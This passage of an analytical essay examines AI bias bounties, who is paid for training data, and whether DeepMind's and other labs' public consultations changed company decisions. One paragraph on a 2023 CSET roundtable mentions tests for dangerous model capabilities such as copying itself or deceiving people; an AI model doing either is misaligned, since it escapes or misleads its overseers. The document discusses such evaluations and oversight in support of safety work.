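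Chou acknowledged in Stockholm that some problems with AI might take three more years of research to solve, so a 90-day deadline would expire long before there was a fix. Bias is also harder to prove than a security flaw. A hacker can prove a flaw exists by getting into a customer's account, but someone who reports biased pictures has to show that they recur and persuade the company that they are unfair. Chou has not said who would judge such reports.

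Non-profits have kept pursuing the idea. Chowdhury co-founded Humane Intelligence, which planned ten bias bounties with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The first offered $10,000 for models that predict whether a prompt will make a chatbot give factual, biased or misleading answers. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with Humane Intelligence, scheduled for late August to the end of October, with another $10,000 in prizes for measuring gaps in open map data. Under the rules, each entry would get a score for how the gaps fell on tribal lands and poorer districts, but that score would not affect the ranking. Only a $500 prize was specifically for discovering bias. Both contests required technical skill, although people who live with a biased system often notice its faults without any. Kucenko and colleagues want organisers to make entry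 easier for people who cannot code.

### Conferences and investors

The requirements Chou suggested would have force because researchers need conferences to accept their papers. She mentioned discussions about retiring datasets that everyone knows are badly biased. One precedent is 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset MIT withdrew in 2020 after researchers found racist and sexist slurs among its labels. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, now tells authors not to use datasets withdrawn by their creators, except to study what was wrong with them.

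Such a rule is needed. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found in 2021 that researchers kept using two datasets of images of people after their creators had taken them down. But the rule covers only datasets that their creators have withdrawn, and Chou did not say who should decide about the others. A conference also can't do much about commercial models whose makers keep their training data secret.

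Investors can reach companies that never submit a paper. Chou wants investors to ask for accuracy, fairness and avoidance of harm, just as Atomico already asks for diversity. She has not said how to measure fairness or what should happen when a company breaks its promise. Nina Rawal, an investor on the Stockholm panel, said her firm asks experts about ethical problems before it invests and relies on its place in the boardroom afterwards. That could work for a start-up, but venture capitalists could not impose such terms on Chou's employer, DeepMind, because it gets its money from its parent company.

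Chou also wants investors to change whom they fund. She told the panel about a friend, one of the most technically able women at DeepMind, who left to start a mental health company. The friend had paying customers but spent a year approaching hundreds of firms and raised nothing, while men with "just words on a screen" were raising millions. This is only one anecdote, but it supports Chou's view that investors decide which problems AI is used to solve.

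### Inclusion in the data, the workforce and the decision

Chou moves between people's data, their jobs and their say in decisions as if more of one would bring more of the others. A community is included in the data when a system learns from its speech, pictures or history, in the workforce when its members help build the system, and in decisions when it can change what the lab does. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* promises inclusion in the workforce when it says technology should be "built by and for those who represent the world we live in".

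A lab might want to train a model on the archive of a Black newspaper, and the community around the paper might refuse. If inclusion were judged only by training data, ignoring the refusal would make the lab more inclusive. A historian hired from the community would help the lab understand the objection, but she could not consent on her neighbours' behalf, and her manager could overrule her. The refusal would have force only if the community had a say in the decision, and respecting it might leave the model with less information about Black history.

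Howard came close to this arrangement by keeping ownership of its recordings and control of their licensing. At first only historically Black colleges and universities could apply to use them, and Howard would decide about everybody else later. Howard can refuse other applicants, but Google, the company with the most obvious use for the data, had permission from the start to use the recordings in its own products.

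Companies may train models on a community's language even if the community refuses to share its recordings. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, declined to give its recordings to technology companies and used them to build its own speech recognition. OpenAI then trained its Whisper speech system on more than a thousand hours of audio from the web that it had labelled as Māori. The law may not prevent such use either. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic did not need authors' permission to train on books it had bought.

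This is awkward for the Obsidian Collection, which exists to make its pictures easy to find, because a lab can probably copy anything the public can find online. The archive could put its best scans behind a login, but then fewer people would see them. It would also have to decide whose refusal counts, since the newspaper, the photographer's family and the people in a picture may all want different things.

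### Who gets paid

When Chou praised the collection on Tech'ed Up, she said it raised huge questions, including "Who gets paid for this and how does that work?" She did not answer that question.

The simplest payment is a wage for the people who write the labels. It pays them for their hours regardless of how valuable the result is, and gives nothing to whoever preserved the newspapers for decades. A lab could instead buy a licence for the archive. Large publishers have negotiated licences, but a small non-profit has little bargaining power, especially if the lab can find similar pictures elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 a book to settle a lawsuit, but that was for downloading pirated copies, so it is a poor guide to what a willing seller could charge.

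Chou said in Stockholm that iTunes and Spotify changed how people listened to music because the industry first changed its licensing. She was making a different point, but archives could follow the music industry's example and license their collections as a group, which would give them more bargaining power. Dividing the money would be harder than in music, because a streaming service can count how often people play a song, while nobody can reliably count how often an AI model draws on one photograph from 1983. The archives could split the fee by the number of items instead, but a blurred picture of a car park would then earn as much as the one of Harold Washington.

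## How much influence DeepMind's consultations gave outsiders

Between 2018 and 2023 DeepMind hosted roundtables, paid for a citizens' jury and sponsored an art exhibition, and most of this work ended in a published report. No DeepMind decision is known to have changed as a result. Most participants were experts. The main exception was the citizens' jury, in which fewer than 30 members of the public considered how institutions such as hospitals and police forces should use AI, not what DeepMind should build.

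### Roundtables and a jury in 2018

In autumn 2018 DeepMind and Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, held three half-day roundtables on how to engage the public about the ethics of AI in public services. The guests included academics, business leaders, AI scientists, ethicists, people from the arts and professional organisers of public consultations. According to Involve's *How to Stimulate Effective Public Engagement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the hosts chose people already interested in the subject, and the guests noticed that some perspectives were missing.

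The hosts set the subject and wrote the briefing papers, but the expert guests chose some of the questions within that subject. The guests struggled to agree on what public engagement was for. Their most useful advice was to ask people about something specific, such as credit scores or facial recognition, rather than "AI" in general. They also wanted organisers to settle in advance who would act on the public's answers and who would report back. Involve addressed the recommendations on how to consult the public mostly to government and to people planning future consultations, so they gave DeepMind little to accept or refuse.

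The public did get a hearing that year, through a citizens' jury that DeepMind funded at the RSA, a London charity that works on social change. A citizens' jury is a smaller version of a citizens' assembly, and this one had 25 to 29 members who met over about four days. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* explains that the charity's research team set the question: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The words "if any" allowed the jurors to answer that there were none.

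The jurors were open to software that helped decide pay rises, broadly supported the use of decision-making software in the National Health Service, and were much more worried about police use of facial recognition. They asked for unbiased training data, independent audits and steps to ensure accountability, such as a right to appeal. A YouGov survey of 2,074 adults, which the RSA commissioned alongside the jury, had found that 60 percent opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors may have been less hostile because they had time to study the subject, or because they were asked under what conditions automated decisions would be acceptable.

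DeepMind could have applied several of the jury's conditions to its own products, but the RSA wrote them for any institution that uses automated decisions, and DeepMind does not seem to have promised a response. The jury was also a form of consultation, because the jurors had no more power than DeepMind's expert guests, although they had more time and a question that let them say no.

### The Aspen Institute discussions

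In late 2022 DeepMind and the Aspen Institute, an American non-profit that convenes policy discussions, brought together two groups of experts online to discuss how AI could lead to fairer outcomes. The Aspen Institute's *Leading technology companies, policy organizations, & universities call for AI technologies* (2023) lists participants from DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Salesforce, several universities, the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Association of People with Disabilities. Some of them could therefore speak for people left out by the participation gap Chou describes, but they did so as representatives of national organisations.

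The hosts sent out definitions and suggested reading beforehand. The resulting report, *A Blueprint for Equitable AI*, came out in February 2023. Its main recommendation was that members of marginalised communities should help define equitable AI, and that developers should hear clearly what those communities want. The participants did not agree on a definition, and the Aspen Institute acknowledged that turning their ideas into practical recommendations would take more discussion. A DeepMind manager who wanted to follow the blueprint would have had trouble working out what to do.

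In the introduction, the Aspen Institute and DeepMind also rejected the idea of pausing AI until all concerns had been addressed, arguing that "no society has survived without progress". That is a poor reason to dismiss a pause, whether or not any guest had argued for one, since a society can make progress in other things while it waits for one technology. The introduction ends with the hope of shaping "markets, norms, and policies", a list very close to the one Chou gave on Tech'ed Up at about the same time. The list is common among policy people, but some of the blueprint's ideas may have originated with DeepMind.

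### The 2023 programme

DeepMind's largest effort followed in 2023. *The Changing Landscape of AI*, Google DeepMind's summary of it, describes nine roundtables that the company designed and ran with civil society organisations. Chou's colleagues Eimear Nolan and Rachel Foley wrote the summary and thanked her, among others, for editorial support.

Nine consultations is a generous count, because one was a Brookings Institution workshop to which DeepMind contributed and another was an exhibition, according to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *What We Learned*. The other seven covered science, the risks of the most advanced AI, data, jobs for people with disabilities, food security, AI policy and lifelong learning. "Civil society" is also a generous description, because the partner on food security, Gro Intelligence, was a commercial data company.

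Google DeepMind's *Programme Background & Process* lists the programme's four questions: how AI should be built, where it should be used, how it should be governed and who should be accountable for its use. Asking where AI should be used leaves sceptics freer to object than asking an industry how it will incorporate the technology, because "not in my school" is a possible answer.

DeepMind let its partners lead the design of each event, since they knew the subject and the people who worked in it. This was the most participatory feature of the programme. A host that hands over part of the agenda and the guest list will probably hear things it did not expect. But the partners were helping DeepMind plan a meeting, not make a decision about AI, and the guests, who came from advocacy groups, universities, governments and companies, gave advice.

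DeepMind's summary is at what looks like a temporary web address, but some partners kept their own records. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that it and DeepMind hosted an online roundtable in July 2023. The participants broadly agreed that much more capable systems were likely within a few years. They discussed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself, helping to make a biological weapon or deceiving people, that a model might have. They thought these tests were a good start but could give only an early indication of some risks.

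Several of them also thought that companies had too much responsibility for managing those risks. They wanted governments to have the technical expertise to support independent audits. CSET wrote that governments should encourage, "or perhaps require", companies to test their systems and report dangerous capabilities. To its credit, DeepMind had co-hosted a meeting where participants supported more oversight of DeepMind. According to the report, however, its themes did not necessarily reflect the views of either host, so DeepMind had not committed itself to any of them.

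The roundtable with Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, was about fairness in how AI developers collect and control data. This is closer to something DeepMind decides for itself, because it chooses data every time it trains a model. Google DeepMind's published list of reports marked the report on this roundtable as "coming soon", but the summary of the whole programme includes some of the comments about data. Participants worried that a person who contributes data may lose privacy, and that a company could use the data for its own outsized gain. They also noted that most efforts to diversify datasets were small. Google DeepMind accepted that some groups have valid reasons to keep their data out of AI, but did not say how it would respond if one of them asked it to do so.

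CSET's guests mostly proposed things for governments to do, so DeepMind could support their proposals without changing its own work. It would have been harder for DeepMind to leave a proposal about training data to someone else.

DeepMind was fairly candid about the programme's limits. It reported that the background reading had influenced how people framed the discussion. Guests found it easier to agree on existing problems than on the future, and they kept returning to generative AI because it was in the news. Working with many partners had brought in a wider range of people but made the results harder to compare. Involve's guests had warned about part of this five years earlier, when they advised organisers to ask about specific uses of AI. The partners did narrow the subject for each event, but the question "How should AI be built?" was still very broad.

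Some findings seem to have surprised Google DeepMind. People in some parts of the world worried more about losing jobs than about safety, and groups that Western debates tend to treat as likely to be left behind showed a lot of excitement about AI. The company promised more conversations, working groups on definitions and standards, and support for projects that had come out of the roundtables. It did not name anything it would build, delay or drop. The summary's stated purpose was to help policymakers regulate AI, so participants may have had more influence on governments than on the company.

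### The "Model Machines" exhibition

Students at Central Saint Martins, a London art college, made the exhibition. Working with DeepMind's researchers, the students had nine weeks to design a future use of AI and build a prototype that visitors could experience. DeepMind set the theme, which was what a world with AI might feel like and how AI might benefit humanity, but the students chose their own concepts.

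An exhibition is a good way to start the shared imagining that Chou wants, but the students had influence only over the exhibits. A student could have designed a machine that made DeepMind's researchers uncomfortable, but no decision depended on her design. For visitors, the exhibition was public engagement, which would count as informing on the scale.

DeepMind has also consulted the public in its research. In a 2024 paper, Stevie Bergman and colleagues described discussions with four underrepresented groups in the United States about how language models should behave. These discussions came closer to the inclusion Chou wants than consulting experts did, but their purpose was to develop a method, and DeepMind had not agreed to follow the participants' answers.

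### What lab staff told researchers in 2022

DeepMind was not unusual in preferring experts. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies data and AI, reports on 12 interviews begun in the autumn of 2022, nine with people working at AI companies and three with outside specialists. The method interviewees mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, generally experts, about the design or usability of a product. Many could name other methods but had used few of them.

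Staff at the labs said that proper participation takes money and time before a company gets anything back. No team was clearly responsible for the work, and people who took it on could clash with the rest of the company. Publishing the results might help a competitor or make the company look bad. Staff also worried about exploiting the people they consulted, and one remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation gave the public no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

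General-purpose AI made consultation harder, because people can comment on a product when they know who will use it and for what. One interviewee said that a general discussion of AI models with members of the public lacked focus and that the company did not find it useful.

The sample was small and anonymous, so it does not show whether DeepMind was better or worse than its rivals. Many interviewees were already interested in participation, which suggests the industry as a whole was doing even less. The interviews are also four years old, and most of them probably took place before companies had felt the full effect of ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), a longer version, noted that AI companies had begun calling for more public participation while some were cutting the ethics teams that would presumably have organised it.

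Groves and colleagues also sorted the methods by Arnstein's ladder and put citizens' juries in the group that gives citizens real power. They cite the RSA jury as a rare public example from the industry, but it does not belong in that group because it had no authority over DeepMind.

### Deliberative polls at other companies

Meta, which owns Facebook, has consulted many more members of the public. In October 2023 it held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, oversaw the design. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants discussed 38 proposals over a weekend. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without joining the discussions, so that the researchers could check whether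 the discussions had changed participants' answers.

Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. The samples were weighted to match each population, but weighting can't remove every difference between people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who don't. About a third of the 16,344 people in the first survey were interested in taking part, and 39 percent of those invited did.

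The clearest results were about whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations. The table gives the percentage in favour before and after the discussions.

| A chatbot may use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without telling the user | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| If the user knows | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
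| If the user knows and can see and delete the history | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |

After the discussions, people were less willing to let a chatbot use their history in secret and more willing if they could delete it. Meta simplified this result in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), announcing that support for using past conversations had risen "as long as people are informed". The share in favour of that proposal rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. Only the version that let people delete their history gained support in all four countries.

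Broxmeyer wrote only that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings because they could help with future work. But by March 2026, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credited the forum with influencing the company's user notifications, its approach to chatbot memory and its choice of a more neutral default style. It also credited an earlier forum with a direct role in adding a tool that automatically detects speech in Meta's virtual worlds.

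Those claims are more specific than anything DeepMind has offered, but Meta made them itself and did not say what it would have done otherwise. One is hard to believe in full. Meta said participants' concern for vulnerable users had informed its product strategy, yet Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

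Meta's forum was a consultation, and Meta made at least some attempt to tell participants what happened to their answers. DeepMind's roundtables fall a little short of that. Meta still controls the forum's agenda, though. It says it picks topics that affect a whole area of policy, "not just a single product", so participants are unlikely to get a vote on whether a particular product should launch.

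A consultation by Anthropic had a small effect that is easier for outsiders to trace. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The next year it added one principle from that exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

In November 2025 Stanford polled 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The poll was run for Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Google was not one of the companies. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the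 agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

None of the companies seems to have made a binding commitment to follow the results. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the participants' views underlined the importance of what her company was already focusing on. She may be right, but a company learns more from a consultation when the public disagrees with it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists the findings but no resulting product changes. The organisers said more companies would join a second forum in 2026.

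### Influence without a record

DeepMind's consultations may have had effects that nobody wrote down. A researcher can hear an objection at a roundtable and drop an idea months later without remembering where the doubt came from. Lab staff told Groves and colleagues that companies had little incentive to publish such things. Nolan and Foley also wrote their summary in the same year as the roundtables, probably too early for a new idea to have reached a product.

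There is therefore no evidence that outsiders changed a DeepMind decision. Showing that they changed none would require minutes in which staff considered a recommendation and rejected it, or a good account from an employee who was there. The lack of any example is still some evidence that they had no effect. Nolan and Foley wanted to show that the programme had been worthwhile, and they included even a lesson about background reading. If a roundtable had changed company policy by then, they would probably have mentioned it.

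Consultation can also be useful before there is a decision to change. DeepMind says it needed a partnership with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases Initiative, a non-profit, to understand where AlphaFold could help with diseases that mainly affect poorer countries. Experts who spoke to the RSA jury learned more about why people objected to automated decisions. Several guests at the 2023 roundtables began exploring projects together. A lab that already knows a disability organisation can call it when a product goes wrong. Early advice is also easier to follow because less has been built.

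Calling a consultation a beginning is a good defence the first time, but it gets weaker with each use. In 2019 Involve said its report had begun to provide a guide to better engagement. In February 2023 Aaron Mertz of the Aspen Institute hoped the blueprint would be "a starting point", and later that year Nolan and Foley called their roundtables "the beginning of a process". After repeated consultations, it is reasonable to ask DeepMind to identify a decision that somebody outside the company influenced.

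Long relationships can also make outsiders more cautious. The RSA, which received DeepMind funding for the jury in 2018, was a partner again in 2023. There is no sign that it softened its findings, but any charity that hopes for another project has a reason to hold back criticism. The Ada Lovelace Institute avoids this pressure by refusing funding from technology companies.

Companies have meanwhile been making important arrangements without the public. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a body that would coordinate pre-release safety testing and incident reporting. The companies would fund it, and Austin objects that no public regulator would oversee it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced embedded access for outside expert evaluators, but not for members of the public.

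Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both labs and governments. A lab could not choose the assembly's members or rule out a pause before they met. But without ties to governments, the assembly would have no obvious way to make a lab follow its decisions.
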